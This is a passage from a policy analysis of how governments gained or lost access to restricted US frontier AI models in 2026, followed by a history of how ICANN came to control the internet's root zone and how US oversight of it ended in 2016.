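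They were still talking when Lutnick's letter arrived. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the organisations that lost access. ENISA probably lost only an offer of access, since it didn't begin testing until September.

The Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026)) and took its case to the White House, because Anthropic could no longer give Europeans access on its own authority. By July an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Axios that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation".

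On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic limited the agency to defensive use and did not include Mythos 5.1, released nine days earlier, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. OpenAI, by contrast, had given ENISA its latest general model, GPT-6 Astra, as well as GPT-5.6-Cyber, Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

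Unlike Britain, the EU has a law, the AI Act, that lets the Commission's AI Office demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require access to them and bring in independent experts. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in Trump's executive order. In the spring, Regnier said the Commission would use the office's enforcement powers to get access to Mythos, if necessary, once those powers took effect in August. When access came, he credited "constructive collaboration" with Anthropic. A company has good reason to collaborate when it knows a regulator can compel it to, so the Act may have helped without anyone invoking it. But the power to inspect a model does not let the EU decide who else may use it.

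### "Trusted partners" at Évian

The allies came closest to a collective arrangement at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several members talked to Lutnick about a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. They argued that better models would let G7 countries build stronger defences against rivals such as China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* describes the talks as exploratory, with nothing agreed.

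Accounts differ on whose idea it was. *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* (2026), a wire story published by Michael West Media, cites three diplomatic sources who said country representatives discussed it with US officials. In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Marta Granados Hernández writes that Lutnick pitched it. The diplomats' account is better sourced, but both could be true of the same dinner.

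The participants also did not settle whether the partners would be countries or companies. If Washington approves companies, a foreign government has no formal part in the process, and its hospitals and banks apply to the Americans individually. If Washington approves countries, a government could vouch for its own organisations and perhaps control their access itself under American conditions. Granados Hernández saw a risk in either version, because access would become a privilege that Washington could grant or remove at will, and allies would compete for places on the list.

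The summit also included a lunch with the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They called for a US-led international coalition to set binding rules for frontier AI, including on access, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The meeting was inconclusive, according to RUSI's analysis.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a trusted-partner scheme for countries. Two weeks after the dinner, the Commerce Department lifted the controls that had prompted the idea, which removed the allies' most urgent reason for wanting it. Institutions then gained access one at a time, as ENISA did. The phrase "trusted partner" still appears in Trump's order, but because the review framework is still secret, foreign governments may not even know whether companies can share models with them.

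Other allied forums produced little more. NATO had access to Mythos through Glasswing before the cut-off, and its members met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. An official expected the closing statement to mention AI and cybersecurity only briefly, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), which draws on a Politico report. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, a former head of cyber policy at NATO, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they lack consensus.

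The United Arab Emirates made the clearest request for a say. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process", so that countries would apply similar standards instead of having them imposed.

### What Pax Silica offers

Sharaf's government did get a place in a different process, Pax Silica, a US initiative begun in December 2025 to secure the supply of what AI depends on, such as chips, minerals, energy and factories. At its second summit, in June, 35 economies signed a statement on AI opportunity. According to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, the grouping itself has 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Bean reports criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but still thinks it is the best-placed grouping of its kind.

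The EU joined Pax Silica in the same month that it lost its offer of Mythos. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) also lists Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Kazakhstan and Costa Rica as members. The German Marshall Fund's analysis names Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea as crucial to making chips, and argues that no credible export regime for frontier AI can work without them. This gives those four countries bargaining power with the United States, but it has not yet given them a say over models.

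On 15 November a smaller group went further. In the San Francisco Declaration, its members agreed on a common framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and promised to protect them together (The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026)). The State Department lists ten governments: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. The *Financial Times* first counted nine, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were likely to join within a week, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

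This is the closest the allies have come to having a voice. A country that helps decide which technologies count as sensitive may influence later controls on them. But the signatories promised to protect the supply chain, and the published accounts mention neither a right to use American models nor a role in choosing who uses them. Five working groups, including one on technology security, are to do the detailed work. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the governments had not settled how to implement the agreement, and that records did not show how much of a $250 million US fund announced in March had been appropriated or spent.

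The administration is also promoting AI sales abroad through the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications, with US government help on financing and export licences. At least 51 per cent of the hardware's value should be American, and the models should come from majority US-owned companies. No group may use downloadable, or open-weight, models from China. The Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), an analysis by GPPi, a Berlin policy institute.

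There is an exception for a "national champion". France's Mistral, for example, could supply the model in a package for the French market if US companies supplied the rest. Commerce decides such cases one by one, without published criteria. GPPi warns that Washington could make access to restricted technology conditional on buying every part of a package from US companies. A buyer would then gain access but find it harder to switch suppliers, since replacing a whole package costs more than replacing a model.

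### Building or downloading a substitute

A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios what governments were concluding about the American offer: "We'll build around what we can't" work with. Several were already trying to do so. Britain had set up a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for domestic developers before the June cut-off, and a private effort aims to raise £1 billion for infrastructure. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission proposed measures to expand European computing and open-source tools, and is working with ENISA on a secure platform for testing advanced models, due by the end of 2026.

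Elsewhere, governments and companies have built models for their own languages and regions. Latin America has Latam-GPT, linked to the region's first supercomputing centre, Southeast Asia has SEA-LION, and the Gulf has Falcon and ALLaM. These models can serve local needs well, and a country that controls one need not worry that the US government will cut off its access, but none is a substitute for Mythos. Even Mistral's and Cohere's models fall below the frontier on estimated training compute.

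The easier substitute is a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi K3. Once a government has downloaded the weights, no one can switch off its copy. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to African and Latin American customers, according to RUSI's analysis.

For most purposes, Chinese open-weight models are a real alternative to American ones, which limits what American companies can demand. They are a weaker alternative to the models that American companies restrict most tightly. The German Marshall Fund's analysis, written after the June cut-off, reported that the best Chinese models did most of what Fable 5 did but were unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A country that wants the strongest tool for finding flaws in its power grid's software still has to ask an American company. A government that relies on open weights also cannot make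 a Chinese developer publish the next version.

### Who has binding powers

Most governments cannot regulate frontier developers where those developers work, so they regulate the use of models at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over AI but host no frontier developer. It collects their provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

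Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of the four subjects. Eleven covered all four, but only five had more than one provision on each. Only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. The prohibitions dealt with what people do with AI nearly four times as often as with what a system can do, so a regulator usually has to wait for someone to cause harm. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Nearly every evaluation body in the sample also lacked the power to act on its findings, which Newton-Rex complained about in the British case.

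The 22 per cent figure measures legal form, so a minor reporting rule counts the same as a power to demand access. A small state's binding law may also influence a developer less than a large market's guidance. The finding about evaluation is more informative, because a legal duty would let a government inspect a model without relying on the developer's voluntary agreement.

Even binding law may have little effect abroad. Companies changed their data systems worldwide to meet the EU's privacy rules because running two systems was expensive. Schwab and colleagues recount an argument that AI rules work differently, because a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give its European customers extra paperwork at little cost. The counter-argument is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks for safety measures in the model itself, and making a separate model for each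 market would be expensive. On that reasoning, the EU could influence how developers build models for everyone, but it still would not decide who gets the restricted ones.

African states have less say over access to frontier AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African governments and the African Union, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. Every strategy heavily emphasized economic development. Six of the thirteen national strategies, including Egypt's and Senegal's, scored low on attention to safety. When governments discussed risks, they mostly focused on disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs. They said little about the concentration of power over AI or dependence on foreign technology, though Kenya's strategy raises data colonialism and the power of platforms.

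Iluobe and Selvan worry that rules made now will shape AI for decades while African governments have little part in making them. Their evidence comes from what governments say in public, so it cannot show what officials asked for in private. Governments short of electricity and doctors also have good reasons to put development first.

However, the record of treaty-making supports their concern. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its 2024 convention on AI, but none was African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the relevant committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. Lack of interest in regulation does not explain this absence, since Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding obligations for AI providers in the study's sample.

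### The cryptography disclosure

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

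Three days earlier, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned of the discovery from the United States, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The British agency confirmed that the weaknesses were new and valid and affected algorithms now in use.

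In this case the restriction was on knowledge, and Britain again did better than most governments because of its ties to Washington. Governments that were not briefed had only the public statement. They could start moving to the new standards, which anyone may use, but they could not tell which of their existing systems were at risk.

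## How did private actors come to run the internet's names and numbers?

In the 1990s, Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California, kept the central lists of the internet's names, as he had since he was a graduate student. Network Solutions, a company in Virginia, sold the names that ended in .com. Both worked under agreements with the US government, but nobody had settled who owned the top of the system, so a government that wanted a say over names first had to work out who was in charge. The question of ownership became pressing between 1996 and 1998, and for part of that time it could have been settled differently.

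### Postel's lists

Postel took on the lists at UCLA, under the university's ARPANET contract with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He kept the job when he moved to the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California. People came to call this work the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA. The IANA functions consist of maintaining the internet's central lists: the root zone, the blocks of IP addresses and the numbers that identify protocols. According to *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), a policy statement by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, IANA was "a function more than an entity". Postel was a government contractor, but officials gave him considerable latitude.

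*Domain Name System Structure and Delegation*, a March 1994 memo by Jon Postel known as RFC 1591, described how he assigned top-level domains. Most of these domains were two-letter country codes, which Postel took from a list kept by ISO, the international standards body, so that IANA would not have to decide "what is and what is not a country". He assigned each domain to a manager, who had to run it competently, treat all applicants alike and have an administrative contact living in the country. The manager was a trustee for both the nation and the internet as a whole, and Postel considered talk of "rights" or "ownership" inappropriate.

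Postel gave national governments no special standing in deciding who managed their countries' domains. He thought that interested parties should have some voice in choosing a manager, and he planned a review panel for disputes, but he generally changed nothing unless all the contenders agreed. A transfer also required the consent of both the old manager and the new one. If a university had taken on its country's domain in 1992 and a ministry asked for it in 1997, the university could refuse indefinitely unless it had behaved badly or run the domain incompetently. Postel probably wanted to keep IANA out of local quarrels, but his rule favoured whoever had come first, and some governments gained control of their domains only years later.

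### Network Solutions and the price of a name

In the early 1990s the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research, took over the civilian side of the internet and invited bids to register names. Network Solutions won the contract. Under the NSF's agreement with the company (1993), the agency would cover the company's costs and pay it a fixed fee until 30 September 1998, at an estimated total of $4,219,339. Registering a name was free.

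On 14 September 1995 the agency let Network Solutions charge $50 a year for each name. The agency explained in *The Internet Grows Up* (1995) that demand had outgrown what taxpayers could fund. By May 1997 the company had registered more than 1.2 million names, according to the Wired News report *US Seeks Alternative Domain Name Plan* (Vesely, 1997). If every holder paid, the fees would have come to about $60 million a year. Thirty per cent went into a fund for internet infrastructure, which would have left Network Solutions about $42 million a year, ten times the estimated cost of the whole original agreement.

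The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain thought this might have been the initial mistake. In *What's in a Name?* (2002), a review of Milton Mueller's history *Ruling the Root*, he suggested that the NSF could have kept subsidising names or allowed only a one-time registration charge. Instead, a research contractor acquired a large business and a strong incentive to defend it.

Network Solutions also ran the "A" root server, which held the master copy of the root zone. Twelve other servers copied it daily. Postel was supposed to decide what went into the root zone, and Network Solutions published it. The arrangement worked as long as they agreed. When Postel wanted to add new domains, Network Solutions told him it would add them only on instructions from the NSF, which had never given such an instruction or been asked for one.

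### The Geneva plan

In 1994 Postel called new top-level domains "extremely unlikely". In May 1996 he proposed adding up to 150 of them to give Network Solutions some competition. Up to 50 new registries would each have the exclusive right to sell names under as many as three of the new domains. Engineers criticised the plan at length but could not agree on a replacement.

That September, IANA and the Internet Society, the engineers' membership body, set up an International Ad Hoc Committee. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), took part. The committee's plan, the Generic Top Level Domain Memorandum of Understanding (gTLD-MoU), would have added seven domains: .web, .arts, .info, .firm, .store, .rec and .nom. A lottery would pick 28 companies to sell names, and they would share one database so that no company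 owned a domain. A policy committee with seats for particular interest groups would oversee them, and WIPO would help settle trademark disputes. Satyendra (1997) reported in a law journal that the committee considered top-level domains a public resource that belonged to no one.

The ITU hosted the signing in Geneva from 29 April to 1 May 1997. About 50 organisations came intending to sign and about 80 did, according to *a view of Geneva meeting* (Crocker, 1997). Dave Crocker sat on the committee, so he was hardly neutral, but he also reported that many participants had arrived with deep concerns.

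The ITU would only circulate the memorandum, keep the list of signatories and help them cooperate, but its secretary-general, Pekka Tarjanne, wanted to replace the existing system. In his opening speech, *Internet Governance* (1997), he complained that it relied on the goodwill of a few people who had the job "largely by historical accident", gave one company a monopoly over the most popular domains, and let one country dominate. He proposed "voluntary multilateralism" because treaty bodies had often stalled when some members wanted them to. Under his approach, those who wanted a solution would sign first and settle the details later.

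The Clinton administration objected to this. A US official told Vesely that the committee had given the ITU and WIPO a part in the plan without their member states' approval. The European Union objected too, and on 1 May the ITU and WIPO held off signing. In June Tarjanne acknowledged to the ITU's council that he had "taken the initiative" in agreeing to look after the memorandum (ITU, *Secretary-General's Remarks*, 1997).

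The objection had some merit, since governments funded these agencies and had not been consulted. But their approval might have been impossible to get. SUNS (1997), a bulletin on trade and development, argued that industry lobbies would have halted the process if the ITU's governing bodies had tried to write the rules. NTIA later listed other complaints: the schedule was too fast, engineers dominated the committee, and business had too small a role. Network Solutions rejected the committee's authority altogether.

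The plan would also have moved decisions about the root to a body that the US government had not set up. The official told Vesely that the US government did not want to run the system itself. This was probably true, but it did not want the system run from Geneva either. On 1 July 1997 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatise the domain name system. The gTLD-MoU had signatories and a detailed design, but its backers had no way to add their seven domains to the root.

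### Six days in 1998

On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed operators of the root servers. He wrote that it was time for "a small step" in managing the internet, and asked them to copy the root zone from a machine at IANA instead of from Network Solutions. The data and the procedure for changing it would stay the same. But he also wrote that IANA should one day edit and publish the root itself.

Eight of the thirteen servers switched. Those at NASA, the Defense Department and an army laboratory stayed with Network Solutions. Users noticed nothing, because both machines held the same list. But if Postel had then added .web to his copy, most root servers would have distributed it.

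The government reacted quickly. Becky Burr, the Commerce official responsible for domain names, told reporters "We're very concerned" and complained that Postel had not consulted anyone (Donelan 2003, *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core*). Ira Magaziner, Clinton's adviser on internet policy, spoke to Postel by phone. On the evening of 3 February, Postel wrote to the operators that the "verification test" was complete and asked them to go back to Network Solutions.

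People still dispute whether it was a test. Crocker argued on a mailing list about internet history that Postel needed to know whether the servers could switch if Network Solutions went "rogue" and started adding domains on its own. Craig Simon (2002), who studied the period and interviewed many of those involved, then published Postel's messages on the same list. He pointed out that Postel's first message had not mentioned a test, and that Magaziner remembered Postel proposing the word on the telephone to save face. Operators who had switched told Simon they had understood the change as a step in a transition. Simon concluded that Postel was trying to put the root where he honestly thought it belonged, and that the change was neither a hijacking nor a technical test.

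Simon has the better evidence, because the first message is the only one Postel wrote before officials objected. Magaziner's memory is less reliable, because he had reasons to present Postel as backing down. Crocker's account may still explain part of the motive, since an engineer who distrusted Network Solutions could want both to test the switch and to leave it in place.

The episode showed that the US government had authority over the root in practice, which the contracts had left unclear. The operators had no contract with Postel, yet most of those outside government followed him because they trusted him. By that measure he had more authority than Network Solutions. But he had to give the servers back when US officials objected, even without a court order. Simon also thought that the threats against Postel made Network Solutions less likely to add domains of its own, because the company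 had seen how officials would respond.

### The Green and White Papers

On 30 January, while eight servers were still copying from Postel's machine, NTIA issued a draft plan known as the Green Paper. It proposed that a new private non-profit corporation take over the lists, with a board of fifteen. Internet users would have seven seats, the regional address registries three, the engineers' architecture board two, the companies that ran or sold domains two, and the chief executive one. The government would add up to five new domains in the meantime.

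NTIA received more than 650 comments. Most supported a private corporation, and a few wanted the United Nations or the ITU to take over. Many commenters, in the United States and abroad, did not want the US government to choose new domains. Some also warned about lock-in, because a business that has advertised a .com address for years cannot take it to another registry, so the registry can raise its price. Others doubted that newcomers could compete with Network Solutions if it kept .com.

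In June NTIA published its final policy, the White Paper, which dropped the detailed rules and was a statement without the force of law. The new corporation would set policy for address blocks, oversee the root servers, decide when to add top-level domains and coordinate protocol numbers. Its headquarters would be in the United States, where the expertise was. NTIA told objectors that any other location would attract similar complaints.

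The White Paper gave governments only a small role. NTIA accepted that they had authority over their own country domains, but held that neither states acting as sovereigns nor intergovernmental bodies should help manage names and addresses. Officials could not represent their governments on the board, though they could give advice without a vote. Later that year the ITU's member states declared in *Resolution 102* (1998) that the management of the internet was "a subject of valid international interest" and that the allocation of names should not favour any country.

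The United States promised to end its oversight. NTIA hoped to hand over before 2000 and set 30 September 2000 as the "outside" date, but missed it by sixteen years. The deadline assumed that the new corporation would be established and stable by then, and the government would decide whether it was.

### A corporation in four months

NTIA left the design of the corporation to "private sector Internet stakeholders," who had until the end of September. In July 1998 about 150 people met in a hotel in Reston, Virginia, for the first session of the International Forum on the White Paper. Anyone who came could take part. Further meetings followed in Geneva, Singapore and Buenos Aires. Mueller's *The Problem of the Root*, the opening chapter of *Ruling the Root*, describes committees gathered in the corners of one room, shouting to be heard.

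Zittrain attended several of the meetings. Participants recorded only the points on which they agreed, which produced pleasant principles but few ways to resolve conflicts. Meanwhile, Postel was circulating draft bylaws concrete enough to found an organisation on, and Network Solutions wrote a rival set. Postel and most of his colleagues opposed a worldwide vote for the board because they feared that an organised campaign could capture it. Network Solutions liked the idea because a large electorate would slow change.

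The organisers of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) filed its articles of incorporation in California on 30 September, according to BTW Media. Postel died on 16 October. That month Commerce told ICANN that it was worried about membership, finances, transparency and conflicts of interest. ICANN amended its documents, and it signed an agreement with Commerce on 25 November. ICANN's first directors were unelected, but under pressure from Commerce it had promised to let an electorate choose half the board, and it tried this in 2000. Only 130 people voted in the election for Africa's director. In 2002 ICANN was about to abolish the global membership.

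### How open was the choice?

According to Malcic's *The problem of future users*, the early phase of this history was "never open". The engineers who built the domain system wanted it to work for people who had not yet joined, which narrowed the designs they would consider. They chose addresses that could always be extended with another name, broad categories such as COM and EDU that outsiders already understood, and a hierarchy in which a domain's holder had authority over everything beneath it except the parts they delegated. Malcic argues that these values reinforced themselves because each newcomer took a place in the hierarchy and then had a reason to maintain it.

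This explains well why the hierarchy had a top that people could fight to control, but not who ended up controlling it, because a UN agency could have run the same hierarchy. Some early choices also did not last. The engineers first required a "responsible person" at each organisation to approve its users. The job went to vice-presidents who let their own passwords expire, and by the end of 1986 the engineers had moved the work to the administrators of the host computers.

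The single root passes the mechanism test more clearly. From January 1996 several groups, including AlterNIC and name.space, offered names under their own top-level domains. Only a fraction of internet users could reach them, because a provider had to point its customers to a different root. Few providers had a reason to do so because few sites used the new names, and few sites wanted the names because most people could not reach them. This advantage of already being widely used is the bonus in Arthur's model, and by 1996 the ordinary root was far ahead.

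But there was a real rival for control of that root. The gTLD-MoU had a written design and about 80 signatories, and the events of January 1998 showed that most operators would have carried its domains if Postel had asked them to. It lacked the consent of the US government. Mueller presents the summer of 1998 as the internet's "constitutional moment", though he adds that more powerful forces soon bypassed the forum and that designing everything from scratch was an illusion. The choice seems to have been widest in the spring of 1997. By the time the forum met, the Clinton administration had ruled out control by governments and by the ITU, and it would decide which private proposal to recognise.

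Chance decided some of this. Postel's post and Network Solutions' contract both date from a time when names were worth nothing, and a different graduate student or bidder could easily have had them. The government, by contrast, had its position because it had paid for the network and held the contracts. Some critics think the result was a mistake. A commentary on the blog CaveBear argues that another choice in 1997 would have brought lower prices, more competition and a more resilient internet. This is plausible on prices but impossible to check. *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (Froomkin, 2000) argued that Commerce was using ICANN to make rules in a way that it could not lawfully do itself, and proposed dividing the names among partners in several countries. Alternatives therefore still had backers after 1998, but they had to displace an organisation that was already running.

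## Why did ICANN outlast attempts to replace it?

The earliest threat to ICANN was its own contract, a 1998 agreement with the Commerce Department that originally expired on 30 September 2000, according to ICANN's *Amendment No. 6 to MoU with U.S. Department of Commerce* (2003). The United States had promised to end its oversight by the same date. If ICANN failed, officials could look for a replacement, but for sixteen years after that date they neither replaced it nor ended their oversight.

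### Deadlines that kept moving

The U.S. Department of Commerce kept extending its agreement with ICANN, and in September 2002 it explained why in its *Statement Regarding Extension of Memorandum of Understanding with ICANN*. The department admitted that it had "frankly been disappointed" by ICANN's slow progress. ICANN still had no agreements with the operators of the root servers, had not set up the independent review that its bylaws promised, and had signed up only four managers of country domains. But more than 100 companies now competed to sell names in .com, .net and .org, the average price had fallen from $50 a year to $10, and ICANN had added seven new top-level domains.

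The department renewed its agreement with ICANN because ICANN had begun to reform itself and an abrupt change of oversight might endanger the stability of the internet. Officials added that "no obvious alternative exists" for the long term. But they also wrote that it was too early to consider alternatives, so there may have been no obvious one partly because nobody in government was looking.

ICANN's memorandum of understanding was extended for one year, with quarterly reports, and then for three more, to September 2006 (*Statement Regarding Extension of Memorandum of Understanding*). A successor agreement ran to September 2009.

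A separate contract covered the IANA functions, which involved keeping the central lists. ICANN took over the staff, computers and intellectual property for this work from the University of Southern California, Postel's old employer. In 2000 NTIA gave ICANN the contract without a competition and at no cost to the government. NTIA awarded it new contracts in 2001, 2003 and 2006, and in 2012 held an open competition, which ICANN won. Under these contracts ICANN processed each request to change the root zone, NTIA checked and authorised it, and Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, published the result.

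### What governments took home from Tunis

In 2001 the UN General Assembly put the ITU in charge of convening a World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The summit gave governments that had missed the founding of ICANN their first big chance to reopen the question of who should be in control. Critics in the Brazilian, South African, Russian and Chinese governments argued that one country should no longer control something the whole internet relied on. Governments influenced ICANN through an advisory committee, and Brazil compared their influence to that of "non-shareholders in a private company", according to the National Research Council's *Signposts in Cyberspace* (2005), a report on the domain name system by a committee of American experts.

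The ITU was the obvious candidate to replace ICANN. The council's committee listed its advantages: about 190 member states, settled procedures, secure funding, long experience with telephone numbering, and legal immunity. Immunity would have removed the risk of lawsuits that had made ICANN cautious about promising a standard of service, but it would also have prevented country-domain managers from suing over bad service. Engineers distrusted the ITU because it had long opposed the protocols the internet runs on. When members disagreed, only governments could vote, and a dispute between governments could go unresolved until the next conference of all the members.

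The ITU's merits were secondary, because no transfer could happen without American consent. Every root server operator would have had to accept the list from a new source. Three of the twelve operators were US government agencies, and six others were based in the United States and might not have wanted to defy Washington. The committee called this "an effective veto".

In 2005, shortly before a UN working group was due to report on the future of internet governance, NTIA published a statement that the United States would keep its historic role in the root of the domain name system. The European Union then disagreed with the United States and asked for international control, but the United States did not change its position.

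The governments at Tunis compromised. They recognised that the existing arrangements had "worked effectively", but also that all governments should have an equal role and responsibility in international internet governance. They agreed that no country should interfere in decisions about another country's domain. They asked the UN secretary-general to convene an Internet Governance Forum, open to companies and civil society as well as states. The forum would have no oversight function and would not replace existing arrangements. They also called for "enhanced cooperation" to let governments carry out their responsibilities on public policy, but not in day-to-day technical matters.

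The phrase "enhanced cooperation" was probably acceptable because nobody defined it. Governments that wanted a new intergovernmental body could read it as a promise to build one, while the United States could read it as a promise to talk. Two later UN working groups on the subject produced controversial reports and no new body, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20*. In February 2006 ICANN made it easier for managers of country domains to take part in its work, but a month later it rejected a proposal to give them more power, according to *ICANN See Clearly Now* (Taylor, 2017), an Emory University undergraduate thesis that reviewed the record of bylaw changes.

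### An affirmation, a split vote and a scandal

When the successor agreement ran out on 30 September 2009, Commerce and ICANN replaced it with an Affirmation of Commitments that had no end date. ICANN promised to act in the interests of internet users worldwide, not only those who took part in its meetings. It also accepted regular reviews of its accountability, handling of security, promotion of competition and database of domain owners. Foreign governments could sit on the review teams alongside NTIA, companies and civil society. This gave them more say than before, but the IANA contract stayed in place, so the United States still authorised every change to the root.

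In December 2012 the ITU's members met in Dubai to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia and several Arab states circulated a proposal to give member states equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, then withdrew it. A non-binding resolution still repeated the Tunis wording on the equal role of governments. The conference split after Iran forced a vote on a sentence about states' access to telecommunication services, which passed by 77 to 33. Of the 144 delegations that could sign the new treaty, 89 signed and 55, including the United States and Britain, did not. The majority could not use the treaty to take control of the root, because the ITU did not hold it and the treaty would not have bound states that refused to sign.

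Six months later Edward Snowden, a former US government contractor, leaked documents showing that American agencies were carrying out mass surveillance at home and abroad. Taylor argues that the leaks did more damage than the invasion of Iraq had done before Tunis, because they concerned the internet itself. On 7 October 2013 the heads of the main internet coordination bodies, including ICANN, met in Montevideo and called for ICANN and the IANA functions to be globalised faster. They warned that the internet might otherwise fragment along national lines. Most of the earlier pressure had come from governments that wanted to replace ICANN as the operator, but now ICANN itself was asking for a change of authoriser.

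### The terms on which Washington let go

On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to give up its role, and asked ICANN to convene those affected and draft a plan. The plan needed broad support. It also had to support the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, satisfy users of the IANA services worldwide, and keep the internet open. NTIA ruled out any proposal that replaced it with "a government-led or an inter-governmental organization solution", as it had in the White Paper of 1998.

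Drafting the IANA stewardship transition proposal took two years. Participants spent more than 26,000 working hours on it and held over 600 meetings and calls, according to NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016). The new structure had two parts.

One part dealt with the lists. ICANN set up a subsidiary, Public Technical Identifiers, to carry out the IANA functions for domain names under a contract with ICANN. If the subsidiary performs badly and every other remedy fails, the names community can have it replaced. The regional address registries made their own service agreement with ICANN, and the engineers who write internet protocols kept the one they already had. The engineers also asked ICANN to acknowledge that the protocol lists are in the public domain and to agree to cooperate in a handover to another operator. In Hirschman's terms, the customers of the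 lists gained a form of exit.

The other part dealt with ICANN's board, which would no longer be constrained by a government contract. A new body, the Empowered Community, can overrule the board. Its five member groups represent generic names, country names, addresses, ordinary users and governments. If the board adopts a budget that the address registries consider ruinous, for example, their group can file a petition, which goes ahead only if at least one other group supports it. ICANN must then hold a public forum to try to settle the dispute. If that fails, the groups have 21 days to decide, and the budget is rejected if four of them vote against it and no more than one objects to the rejection. Dismissing the whole board also takes four groups, and dismissing a single director takes three. As a last resort, the community can enforce its decision in California courts.

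American opponents of the transfer argued that the United States was abandoning its duty to protect the internet from China, Russia and Iran. Mueller, who had taken part in ICANN for many years, replied that American oversight was never meant to do this, since the Commerce Department had refused to write protections for free expression into its arrangements with ICANN. Senator Ted Cruz and his allies tried to stop the transfer through a funding bill and failed. In the last week of September 2016, the attorneys general of Arizona, Texas, Oklahoma and Nevada sued, and on 30 September, hours before the handover, a federal judge refused to block it (UPI (2016)).

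The judge, George Hanks, found the states' predictions speculative. He also noted that any harm ICANN had already done them "happened under the exact regulatory and oversight scheme" they wanted to keep (Murphy, 2016, *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed*). The states dropped the case on 14 October (*IANA Transition*, blog post, 2016).

The IANA contract ended on 1 October 2016, and the US government stopped checking each change to the root. ICANN still ran the lists, now through its subsidiary, and Verisign still published the root, now under a contract with ICANN. Both remained American organisations under American law.

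How much power the government gave up is open to dispute. In 2016 NTIA described its role as "limited and clerical", because it only checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures. Eleven years earlier, the National Research Council's committee had described the same role as the final authority over the root. Both descriptions seem accurate, since NTIA had to approve every change and could therefore refuse one. The contract also let NTIA choose a different operator when the term expired, which its description leaves out. The administration was defending the transfer against Congress at the time and had a good reason to make the role sound small.

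### The review of December 2025

When the United Nations reviewed the results of the World Summit twenty years after Tunis, the old disagreement returned almost unchanged. Russia and several developing countries, among others, wanted to add a governmental track to the Internet Governance Forum, with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the forum rejected this because it would have given states a separate venue for making decisions. Global Partners Digital (2025), a British digital-rights organisation, reported complaints from developing countries that governments and companies in the Global North increasingly make the decisions that affect them.

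The talks nearly failed. On 12 December governments objected to 55 of the 127 paragraphs in the draft, and the United States said it could not support the document. Leading American technology organisations then wrote to the State Department asking it to keep backing the forum and the multistakeholder approach. The president of the General Assembly worked out a final version, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 17 December. The United States listed many reservations but did not call for a vote.

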